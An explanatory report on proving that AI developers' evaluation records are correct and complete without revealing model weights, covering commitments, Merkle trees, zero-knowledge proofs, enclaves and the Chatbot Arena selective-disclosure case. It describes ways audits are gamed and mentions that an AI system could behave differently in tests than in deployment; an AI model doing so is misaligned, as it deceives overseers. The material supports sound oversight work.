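# Proving that an AI developer's disclosed evaluation records are correct and complete without revealing the model

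## What a regulator would need proved, and the tools for proving it

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, or how it tends to behave, such as whether it refuses to help someone make a pathogen. Developers run evaluations many times while they build a model, then report some of the results to regulators and the public, mostly in system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. The reporting is patchy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which looks at outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, found that public reports of third-party audits vary a lot between developers and even within one, and that system cards often mention the outside testers only in general terms.

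Suppose a developer gives a regulator 40 evaluation records, all with reassuring results. The regulator needs proof that the records are correct and that the developer left none out. The simple way to check would be to give the regulator the model and free access to the company's computers. Developers don't want to do that, so the regulator has to rely on what they can prove while keeping the model secret. Cryptography can prove a lot about records that the developer has already committed to a fixed log, but it can't help with a test run that was never logged. Evidence about unlogged runs has to come from hardware, network traffic, witnesses or the law.

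The developer has several things to keep secret. The weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are the product itself, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The architecture (how the weights fit together) and the training data are trade secrets. Prompts and test methods show how the company gets the most out of its models, and a leaked test question can end up in somebody's training data. The number of runs is also sensitive because it reveals how fast the company works and how often it repeated a test before getting a result it liked, but a regulator who suspects cherry-picking would want to know that number.

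### Four ways a set of records can mislead

A run is one execution of one evaluation on one version of a model, with fixed settings. The evaluation record stores that run's model version, test, settings, time, transcript and score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that also includes the random seeds, the tool configuration and every failure and retry, in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the run.

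A developer can cheat with evaluation records in four basic ways. It can invent a score that no run produced. It can report a real result from a different model, such as a heavily safety-trained version that it never ships. It can withhold a record from its log. Or it can run an evaluation and never log it.

If a developer invents results or swaps models, the disclosed records are incorrect. Withholding records or leaving runs unlogged is a worse problem, because the records are then incomplete and can give a wrong overall picture even when each one is true. Developers have done a version of this on a public leaderboard, where they tested several private variants of a model and published the best.

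Evaluation records can also be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) works through a case in which auditors notice that one benchmark suite ran twice before a release. The first run showed a six-point swing on a reasoning benchmark. The engineer reran the suite with a new random seed on another machine, got numbers in the usual range, and released the report without finding out what had caused the swing. The auditors could ask about it only because both runs were logged, and they would have missed it if the first run had happened outside the logging system.

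*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction for tests of AI agents. It separates "sufficiency", whether an outsider can recompute a claim from the evidence the tester kept, from "coverage", whether that evidence covers all the experiments the tester committed to. An ordinary signed log can preserve every byte it contains without establishing either property.

### Hashes and commitments

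A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-224, a standard hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 56 hexadecimal digits starting with 730e109b. Adding a full stop to the sentence flips 111 of the hash's 224 bits, and the new hash starts with 619cba8e. Anyone who holds the old hash can therefore tell that the sentence has changed.

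*Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency NIST, lists three things that should be infeasible for an approved hash function: finding an input that produces a randomly chosen hash, finding a second input with the same hash as a given one, and finding any two inputs with the same hash. Protection against the third, called collision resistance, matters most here because the developer writes its own records. Without it, a cheating developer could prepare two records with the same hash, one flattering and one damning, file the hash, and decide later which record to show. NIST puts the collision strength of SHA-256 at 128 bits, so finding such a pair would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. The older SHA-1 has less than 80 bits, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

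A hash commits the developer to a record but does not hide the record very well. If the secret is a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the regulator can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer can mix in a long random number before hashing and keep that number secret until it is time to reveal the score. Zhu and Chang use a fresh 32-byte random number for each private value.

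The result is a commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope held by the regulator. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties it needs. It must be hiding, which means it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, which means the developer cannot feasibly open the same commitment to two different contents.

A toy version of a scheme by the cryptographer Pedersen makes both properties visible. Micali, Rabin and Kilian, in *Zero-Knowledge Sets*, use the scheme as a building block. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random r and publishes

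c = gᵐ · hʳ mod p

where p is a prime, and g and h are fixed public numbers. ("Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p.) Take p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3. Say the model completed 7 of 10 dangerous tasks. The developer picks r = 4 and publishes 2⁷ · 3⁴ mod 23, which is 18. The regulator learns nothing from the 18, because for every possible score from 0 to 10 there is some r that gives the same number. This hiding is perfect, and no amount of computing power breaks it.

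The binding is weaker. With numbers this small, the developer can find that 2¹ · 3² is also 18, then later open the envelope and falsely claim that the model completed only one task. To find a second opening in general, the developer has to know which power of 2 gives 3 (mod 23, it is the eighth). This is the discrete logarithm problem, and the binding depends on its being hard to solve. In a toy group anyone can solve it by trying a few powers, but for suitable primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has a feasible method on existing computers.

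Commitments work on models as well as scores. Luck and colleagues describe the standard use, in which the company publishes a commitment to its weights during the audit, and later proofs about the deployed model have to match it. A company that passes with one model and then serves customers another cannot produce those proofs. But the switch will be caught only if somebody keeps asking for proofs after the audit.

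### Merkle trees

A developer with thousands of records can use a Merkle tree to combine their commitments into one string instead of publishing each commitment separately. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, works through an example with seven entries that applies directly to evaluation records.

The developer hashes each of the seven records to get H1 to H7, then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and H5 and H6 give H56. H7 has no partner in this round and carries over to the next, where H12 and H34 give H1234, and H56 and H7 give H567. Hashing those two together gives the root. Changing one character in any record changes the root.

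To prove that record 4 is in the tree, the developer hands over the record and three hashes: H3, H12 and H567. The regulator hashes the record to get H4, combines it with H3 to get H34, combines that with H12 to get H1234, and combines that with H567. If the result equals the root the developer published earlier, the record was in the tree. The three hashes, called the membership path, expose none of the other six records as long as each record went into the tree with its own secret random number. The path has at most six hashes for 40 records, or 192 bytes with SHA-256, and at most 20 hashes for a million records.

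A membership path proves only that a particular record is in the tree. The developer can produce 40 valid paths whether the tree has 40 leaves or 41. To rule out a 41st leaf, the regulator can demand all the leaf hashes and rebuild the root from them, but this reveals the number of runs. The regulator also sees only the hashes of any undisclosed records. If the disclosure rules let the developer keep some records private, a further proof is needed to show that each undisclosed record qualifies.

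Hiding the number of runs is hard. Micali and colleagues designed a way to commit to a set and then prove whether any given item is a member, and they describe the set's size as the most difficult thing to conceal. The natural way to prove that an item is absent is to prove that it differs from each of the n hidden members, but that proof gets longer as n grows, so its length reveals an upper limit on n. Their construction avoids this. A verifier who has seen proofs that ten different items are in the set knows that it has at least ten members, but can't rule out ten million.

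### Zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike most proofs, a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement it proves is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined these proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. Here the developer is the prover, who makes the claim, and the regulator or its auditor is the verifier, who checks it.

A standard example has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind verifier who suspects that they are identical. He holds them behind his back, shows one, hides it, and then at random shows either the same ball or the other one. The prover tells him whether he switched. If the balls differ in colour, she is right every time. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. This property, called soundness, means that a cheating prover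 has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

The verifier learns nothing secret because he did the switching and already knows the right answers. He could have written out the whole conversation in advance without the prover, so he cannot have learned from it which ball is red. Cryptographers formally define a proof as zero-knowledge if someone who doesn't know the secret could fake a transcript that looks just like the real one.

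For an evaluation, the public part of the claim is a commitment c, a test T and a score s. The private part is the weights w and the random number ρ that went into the commitment. The developer proves that it knows some w and ρ for which

c = Commit(w; ρ) and Score(w, T) = s.

If the test is also secret, a commitment to the test takes the place of T. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifiable testing, alongside verifiable training (these weights came from that data and procedure) and verifiable inference (this answer came from that model). Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than making one, which suits a regulator with a small budget. In the survey's set-up, both sides work from a circuit, a fixed layout of additions and multiplications, and the weights are secret inputs to it. The layout can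 reveal much of the architecture unless the developer takes extra steps to disguise it.

From here on, "completeness" has the regulator's meaning, that no record that belongs in the disclosed set is missing. Cryptographers use the word for an unrelated requirement of their proof systems, that an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds.

A correct score can also overstate what a model can do. Luck and colleagues played a dishonest developer who knows the audit questions in advance, and forged training data to suit them. Their model earned a certificate for over 99% accuracy on the audit set but scored below 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. The cryptography worked and the certified score was accurate, but the audit set was no longer a fair sample of such questions. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly open to this type of attack.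 They propose testing on fresh data that the developer couldn't have seen.

### The target, stated formally

This section uses the following notation to state what the regulator wants. S is the set of all runs within a defined scope, such as every biosecurity test on any version of a given model in the first half of the year. L is the committed log. D is the set of records that the developer discloses. P is the rule that determines which runs the developer must disclose. Where a legal duty to disclose exists, the law supplies P. The notation treats a run and its truthful record as the same object, r.

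Correctness concerns the members of D: for each one, the score must be what the stated model produced on the stated test with the stated settings. Completeness needs two equations to hold:

D = {r in L : P(r)} and L = S.

In words, the developer disclosed everything in the log that the rule covers, and the log contains everything that happened.

In a hypothetical case, a developer carries out 45 runs and logs 43 of them. The rule covers 41 of the logged runs, but the developer discloses only 40. A good cryptographic check of the first equation will detect the missing record. It won't detect the two unlogged runs, so it will pass once the developer discloses the 41st record. The first equation can be checked mathematically because it relates D and L, which the developer has already fixed, whereas S depends on what happened on some computers.

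In a small experiment, Zhu and Chang committed in advance to a list of 30 simulated sales negotiations between AI agents, each of which had to end in a signed receipt. When they held back one receipt, their checking program did not pass the set and reported that coverage was inconclusive. But they also state that no system of receipts can detect an interaction that never reached the point where receipts begin. One operator held all the local keys in their prototype, so the experiment shows that the bookkeeping works but doesn't test it against a determined cheat.

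The equations also have a weakness, because the rule P relies on labels that the developer wrote. If P covers every run on a release candidate, a developer can log a bad run as a debugging exercise, and the first equation will still hold. So the regulator needs some assurance about the records it never sees, at least for the fields that P depends on.

The scope of S can be gamed in similar ways. If an engineer kills a run that is going badly after 200 tasks and starts again, a sensible scope has to count the killed run. Otherwise, developers could discard bad results by stopping early. Zhu and Chang fix a retry policy before the experiment starts, for this sort of reason. *Evaluation Cards* similarly calls for testers to commit in advance to which results and comparisons they will report, so that nobody writes P after seeing the scores.

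### The size of one evaluation

Whether any of this is practical depends on how much must be proved. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks, in which the model reads and writes 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, involves 10⁸ tokens in a single run. That is a reasonable size for tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps.

Committing to such a run takes very little computation. The transcript is about 400 megabytes, assuming about four characters per token, and an ordinary laptop can hash that in seconds. Zhu and Chang measured the overhead of their receipts at 0.021% of the models' running time.

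Proving that the model produced those tokens is much harder. If a proof system needed one second of machine time per token, a figure chosen only to illustrate scale, one run would take 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, and the regulator's 40 records would take about 127 years. A developer could spread the work over many machines, but it would still have to pay for them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of which governance tools are ready for use, puts the cost of such proofs for the largest models orders of magnitude above what is commercially viable and rates the method "Requires R&D".

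### Which evidence reaches which failure

Secure hardware can substitute for zero-knowledge proofs and requires less computation. An enclave is an isolated environment on a chip whose operator cannot read or alter what runs inside it, provided the hardware is secure. The chip signs an attestation, a statement of which code ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that runs safety benchmarks this way, so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested on which benchmark. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as mathematically stronger but computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Anyone relying on an enclave must trust the chip's maker.

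Some evaluations can't be carried out inside a proof or a chip because the score depends on a human grader or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks that rely on such outside resources and points to known limits on short proofs for them, even when nothing needs to be kept secret.

Three other tools address missing records. An authenticated data structure is a database whose answers come with proofs that they are correct and omit nothing, relative to a short commitment. A public log issues receipts, which are signed promises that a particular record is in the log. An outsider who holds a receipt can later show that the record is missing. Registration records a planned run before anyone knows the result. The table compares these tools against the four failures and adds two kinds of evidence that come from examining the developer's premises directly.

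| Evidence | Invented result | Different model | Logged record withheld | Run never logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Yes | Yes, if the commitment matches the deployed model | No | No |
| Enclave with attestation | Yes, if the hardware holds | Yes, on the same two conditions | No | No, if the run took place outside the enclave |
| Authenticated data structure | No | No | Yes | No |
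| Public log with receipts | No | No | Yes, for records with a receipt in outside hands | No |
| Registration before the run | No | No | Yes, for registered runs | Only if the developer registered it first |
| Recording of data-centre traffic | In part, by comparison with the recording | In part | In part | Yes, on the machines under watch |
| Inspection and legal penalties | Possible, without certainty | Possible, without certainty | Possible, without certainty | Possible, without certainty |

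## Chatbot Arena: what leaving out bad results is worth

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry method, which accounts for each opponent's strength. The scores work like Elo ratings in chess, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The site started in 2023 and within two years had become the standard way to compare chatbots.

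Chatbot Arena is also the best-documented case of AI developers publishing their good results and dropping the rest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model on the site at once and published the score of only one. The study covered 2 million battles (pairwise votes) and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena's public datasets leave out the private tests, so the researchers also scraped about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models which company had made them.

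*The Leaderboard Illusion* counts 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision tasks brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are rough, since a model can misidentify its developer and a sample of a few thousand battles could easily miss a variant. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. The conference abstract adds that, after the 27 private tests, Meta made one model public, which ranked second.

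Meta's public entry also differed from the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators called the entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

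The private testing did not break Arena's rules. Arena publishes results only for models that the public can use, so the other variants' scores fell outside its disclosure rule. In the notation of the previous section, the log L was Arena's own database, and the rule P covered only released models. A cryptographic check that Arena had published everything P covers and a proof that each published score was correct would both have passed, because the bias came from P itself.

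### The expected best of 27

Suppose a developer submits n variants that are all equally good. Each one's score is its true quality plus some noise, because only a limited number of people vote on it. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and independent between variants, then publishing only the highest score inflates it on average by

E[max(Z₁, …, Zₙ)] · σ

where each Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. This comes to 0.56σ for two variants, 1.54σ for ten, 2.0σ for 27 and 2.5σ for a hundred. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra tries.

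Converting this to leaderboard points requires σ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates it by resampling 4,676 Arena battles, with a median of 163 per model. With so few votes, picking the best of 27 adds about 45 points. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so at 3,464 votes, the median for a newly launched model, the paper projects a gain of only 10 points.

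Singh and colleagues got much bigger numbers from their simulation. The main text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for just 10, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The operators objected strongly in *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that Singh and colleagues simply drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on how wide a curve they picked. The operators ran their own simulation from real Arena data and put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

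The operators seem to be right about how much luck can add to a score. Scaling Messing's estimate to 50 variants and 3,000 votes gives about 12 points, close to their figure of 11. But the leaderboard is crowded enough that 11 points would still move a typical model up three or four places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, note that the top model was beating the 20th-ranked one only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or about three points per place.

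Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the error ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That's true, but a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Hays and colleagues proved that extra copies can raise a developer's chance of coming first even when every copy is public, because each copy is another chance at a high score. They propose making developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores.

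### When the variants really differ

Real variants are not equally good. If their true qualities are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the best of 27 will score about 2.0 · √(τ² + σ²) above the average variant, and a fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is luck. With made-up but reasonable values of τ = 20 and σ = 5, the winner scores about 41 points above average, of which 2.4 points are luck and the rest is a real difference in how much Arena's voters like the model.

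The operators think this part is fine because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That's fair if the developer then releases that model, but the argument is weak if the winning variant was specially tuned to please voters, as Meta's was. The real differences between variants can also be large. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a bigger Aya model, both strong candidates on internal tests, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

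Variants of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their noise is not independent, and picking the best of them gains less than picking the best of the same number of independent models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that the best of 27 variants needs the same lead to be convincing as the best of 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how similar the variants are assumed to be.

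### What Arena changed

Arena replied in writing that private testing had always been open to every developer and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It also promised some changes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag in September 2025 for any model tested anonymously before its release. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the public version.

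This is a sensible fix for luck, because votes cast after the developer has made its choice don't share the bias, but it doesn't reveal the discarded variants. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap private variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time. The later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test multiple variants, get the results privately and withdraw a model partway through. But for models that are already public, nobody can stop testing once it starts, and Arena publishes the score.

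### Why silence gives nothing away

Under an economic argument called unravelling, which Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, suspicion alone would force developers to publish everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the steps. The firm with the best news discloses it, so the audience knows that any silent firm has something worse. The firm with the second-best news then has to disclose to avoid being mistaken for a firm with worse news, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

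The argument requires the audience to know that the evidence exists. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts. In his model, a manager might have no information and can't prove that he has none. The audience can't assume the worst when a manager is silent, because he could be hiding bad news or have nothing to report.

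A small example shows how much this matters. Say a safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, with higher being safer, and a developer has run the test with probability p. The developer publishes its score if that makes it look better than silence would. Let v be the score that a sensible regulator assumes on seeing silence. It has to equal the average over developers with no score and developers hiding a score below v:

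v = [(1 − p) · 50 + p · (v/100) · (v/2)] / [(1 − p) + p · (v/100)]

If p is one half, v is about 41. Every developer with a score under 41 stays quiet, and the regulator treats it as if it had scored 41. If the regulator is 90% sure that the test took place, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99% it falls to 9. With complete certainty, the cut-off is zero and Grossman and Milgrom's result holds again.

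Evaluations usually involve many runs, which gives the developer more ways to choose what to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a model by Shin in which the evidence is a set of yes-or-no signals and the sender can show any subset of them. The paper also analyses a sender who hides poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. A developer with 45 runs can do the same by presenting 40 good ones as the whole set. Unless the regulator knows how many runs there were, it can't tell this developer from an honest one that did only 40.

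### What a credible count would change

If a developer could prove how many runs it had done, the regulator could correct for the selection. Yang and Chen give an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed benchmarks. The top model's lead passes an ordinary statistical test, but nobody outside the company knows how many variants it privately tried. In the simplest version of Yang and Chen's calculation, using the middle of their three main assumptions about how alike the variants are, the lead still holds up if the developer tried a dozen variants but not if it tried 20.

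A proven count would also restart the unravelling. A regulator who sees one result and knows that 26 more exist can assume the missing ones are bad, which gives the developer a reason to publish any that are better than the regulator assumes.

It isn't enough for the developer to declare the count. Yang and Chen point out that a declared count doesn't show how the developer chose its candidates. Their correction doesn't cover a developer who uses each score to adjust the next variant. Registering the runs in advance would help.

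Developers might also gain from a credible count. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, modelled a biased researcher whose audience can't see how much research he does. He ends up disclosing everything, but he has to do more research than he would if his effort were visible, which leaves him worse off. The extra research can benefit society, though. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied product safety tests and found conditions under which hidden testing leaves both the tester and the decision maker better off. A regulator might worry that a company that must account for every run has less reason to look for problems.

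### Safety evaluations

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a high score is the unfavourable result, so a dishonest developer would report only its lowest score. Suppose a model can complete 20% of a class of dangerous tasks, and the developer must show a score below 15% on a random sample of 50. One honest run would pass by luck about 19% of the time. With four independent runs, the chance that at least one passes is 57%, and with 27 it is 99.7%. The developer can then disclose a single passing run, and that record will be correct even though the other runs are left out.

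For some dangers, whether a model can succeed at all matters, not its average score. If a model breaks into a secure network in one attempt out of ten, the nine failures are little reassurance. The regulator most needs the record of the successful attempt, which is also the record the developer has the most reason to leave out.

Automated scoring gives a developer more opportunity to pick favorable results. Many safety tests use another AI model as the judge, and Messing found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the total variation on the safety benchmark AILuminate, more than any other source. Collecting more test questions doesn't remove this variation. When Messing replaced Arena's human voters with a single AI judge and a single prompt, the projected gain from picking the best of 27 was 41 points at 3,464 votes per model, compared with 10 points for human voters.

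Arena's main defence is that new votes soon correct a lucky score, but nothing similar happens with a test that only the developer runs. Independent results are rare for benchmarks in general. *Evaluation Cards* examined about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Singh and colleagues could detect Meta's variants because the variants were answering questions on a public website, whereas safety tests run inside a company leave no public data for outsiders to collect.

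## Proving a benchmark score for a hidden model

A regulator who can't watch a company's tests could ask for a proof of each score instead. The company would keep its weights secret and provide a zero-knowledge proof that a model with those weights got that score on that test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the first system that could do this for almost any type of machine learning model.

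They wanted to catch both invented scores and swapped models. In their example of a swap, which they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a vendor reports the safety results of a fine-tuned model, then serves the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better.

### Turning the model into a circuit

The system uses a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check later without contacting the prover. The developer first has to rewrite the model as a circuit of additions and multiplications on whole numbers. South and colleagues' software, ezkl, does this automatically for any model saved in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks.

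A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Say the inputs are 3, 1 and 2, and the weights are 2, −1 and 4. The circuit keeps a running total, which goes from 6 to 5 to 13. At each step, the new total must equal the old total plus the next input times its weight. A developer who reports a final total other than 13 has to break at least one of these constraints. Some operations aren't sums or products, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For those, the circuit includes a table of permitted input and output pairs, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

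Checking every constraint directly would take the regulator as long as running the model, and it would expose the weights. The proof system instead encodes all the numbers as polynomials, commits to them and tests them at a random point. This works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about 16 million and the point is chosen from 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, a typical number, a false calculation has roughly a 1 in 2²³⁰ chance of passing.

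The software has to scale up the model's decimal weights and round them to whole numbers. South and colleagues report that this can shift the model's outputs by a few percent. The developer can check how the rounded copy scores before generating any proofs, but the proof still covers only the rounded copy's score. The rounding could matter for a model that writes long answers, since one changed word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

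### From circuit to attested score

The software generates two keys from the circuit. The developer keeps the proving key, which can be enormous, and gives the regulator a verification key of a few kilobytes. Making the keys requires public parameters, which are generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. South and colleagues use parameters from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their share of the secret.

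The developer then runs the test as usual and saves each question x with the model's answer y. For each pair, the developer generates a proof that a model with secret weights W gives answer y to question x. Every proof also contains H(W), a hash of the weights, so the regulator can check that the same model answered every question. If the test is public, the regulator can also check the questions against the published list, so the developer can't omit the ones the model got wrong unnoticed.

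Finally, the developer combines the proofs into what South and colleagues call a verifiable evaluation attestation. The simplest way is to put them all in one file, which was less than 100 megabytes for a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The regulator sees every answer and can calculate things the developer never reported, such as whether a facial recognition system with good overall accuracy does much better on white and male faces. However, a competitor could use the answers to train a copycat model.

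Another option is to make one more proof that checks all the others and combines their answers. This takes more computation and reveals just as much, so it makes sense mainly for posting results to a blockchain.

The most private option is a custom circuit that checks the individual proofs, compares each hidden answer with the correct one, and outputs only the score. The regulator might learn only that the model behind H(W) got 943 out of 1,000. Each type of test needs its own scoring circuit, and somebody has to check that the scoring code is right. Programming tests are especially hard because the score depends on running code that the model wrote. To keep that code secret, the developer would also have to prove what happened when it ran.

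The choice between these options matters a lot for safety tests, because a regulator who sees only a score of 943 out of 1,000 can't tell whether the 57 failures are scattered at random or all concern the same pathogen.

### What it costs

South and colleagues timed their system on a range of small models. Each time listed below is for a single proof, which covers one pass through the model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
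|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1.07 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Checking a proof is quick in every case, so the developer does nearly all of the computation. Proving time depends more on the number of operations a model performs than on its number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT takes so much longer to prove than the larger image generator. The main obstacle is the size of the proving key, which the machine has to hold in memory. South and colleagues ran their first experiments on a server with a terabyte of RAM.

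A language model needs one pass for every token it writes. Proving nanoGPT's results on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take about 32 days on one machine. The developer can split the work between machines because it has all the model's answers before it starts proving. Still, South and colleagues say their system is too slow for frontier models. Much faster systems have been built since, but even they struggle with long answers from large models.

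The circuit also reveals the general type of model, such as a transformer or an image network. South and colleagues think future versions could hide details such as the number of layers, but the proofs would be larger.

### Tying the deployed model to the tested one

An attested score applies only to the weights behind H(W), which customers never see. *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* (Garg, Goel et al.) contrasts this with a financial audit, where everyone reads the same balance sheet that the auditor certified. Customers see only the outputs of a certified AI model, so it is difficult to detect whether the company has swapped in a different one. The auditor could keep a copy of the model and rerun customers' questions on it, but companies may not want to hand the model over. The company also pays the auditor, which might put pressure on the auditor.

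South and colleagues propose letting users challenge the provider to prove that the model behind H(W) gives the answer they received to their question. A provider that can't produce the proof fails the challenge. Users don't have to wait for proofs, because the provider can save each question and answer and generate the proof later. Since proofs are expensive, users might pay a fee for each challenge and collect a reward if the provider fails.

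If a substitute model's answers differ from the tested model's on one question in ten, 44 random challenges are enough to expose it with 99% probability. But as South and colleagues acknowledge, a later proof shows only that the provider has a model that can give the answer, and a different model may have given it at the time. A cheap substitute therefore passes whenever its answer matches the tested model's. Chatbots also pick their words partly at random, so the provider would have to record those random choices to reproduce an answer.

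In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues consider full zero-knowledge proofs most suitable for on-demand audits. For a service that handles many requests, they describe a method that needs less computation, in which the provider proves a random sample of answers and ties the rest to a chain of hashes.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also bring up Volkswagen, but for a different reason. Volkswagen's software behaved one way in tests and another way on the road, and they warn that an AI system could do the same. No check on H(W) would catch this, because the weights are identical in both settings. A company could also have models that it uses only internally, which would have no outside users to issue challenges.

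### ZkAudit: adding the training data

South and colleagues' proofs start from finished weights and don't show how the developer trained the model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a protocol that extends these proofs to training.

The developer commits to every training example and uses public random numbers to set the training order, so that it can't pick an order that steers the result. It trains the model, proves each training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. An outsider can then propose an audit function, which can be any calculation on the data and the weights. If the developer agrees to run the function, it publishes the result with a proof that the calculation used the committed data and weights.

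Some of these audits were cheap. To check whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the film's place in the ranking from a random sample. This cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. (Their sample sizes, 600 and 14,979, correspond to 90% confidence.) Checking whether any image in a training set resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to measure the effect of changing its inputs or settings, cost $8,456. For comparison, they cite an average cost of $13 million for a financial audit of an S&P 500 company.

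A function similar to the copyright check could, in principle, determine whether any training examples resemble the questions in a safety test, without exposing the training data. It would need a good measure of resemblance, since a paraphrased question can help the developer as much as an exact copy.

These prices are for small models, though. Proving the training of an image classifier cost as little as $282 if the developer accepted a loss of up to 1% in accuracy, but for the largest version, one training step on one image took 47 to 328 seconds to prove at the precisions tested. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proofs of training substantially harder than proofs of a model's answers, because training runs are so long and each step depends on the ones before. Garg and colleagues needed about an hour to prove a two- or three-second training run for logistic regression, a much simpler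 method than a neural network. At that ratio, three months of training would take at least 300 years to prove on the same hardware.

ZkAudit has two other limitations, which Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state themselves. It reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

### A valid proof on a known test

Both systems can prove how a model did on a fixed set of questions, but the regulator usually wants to know how it will do on new ones. South and colleagues note that a developer could train a model to game the benchmark, serve that same model to its customers, and pass every check even though the model is bad.

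Luck and colleagues' model scored over 99% accuracy in the audit but under 30% on fresh questions. Of the nine published schemes they examined, three are vulnerable as designed, and another three are vulnerable if the audit uses a public dataset, which their designers suggest as an option. Of the three that held up, two rely on checking the answers the model gives customers after release.

Adding a proof of training doesn't fix this. A dishonest developer can follow the declared training procedure exactly, prove it, and still end up with a model that does well only on the audit questions.

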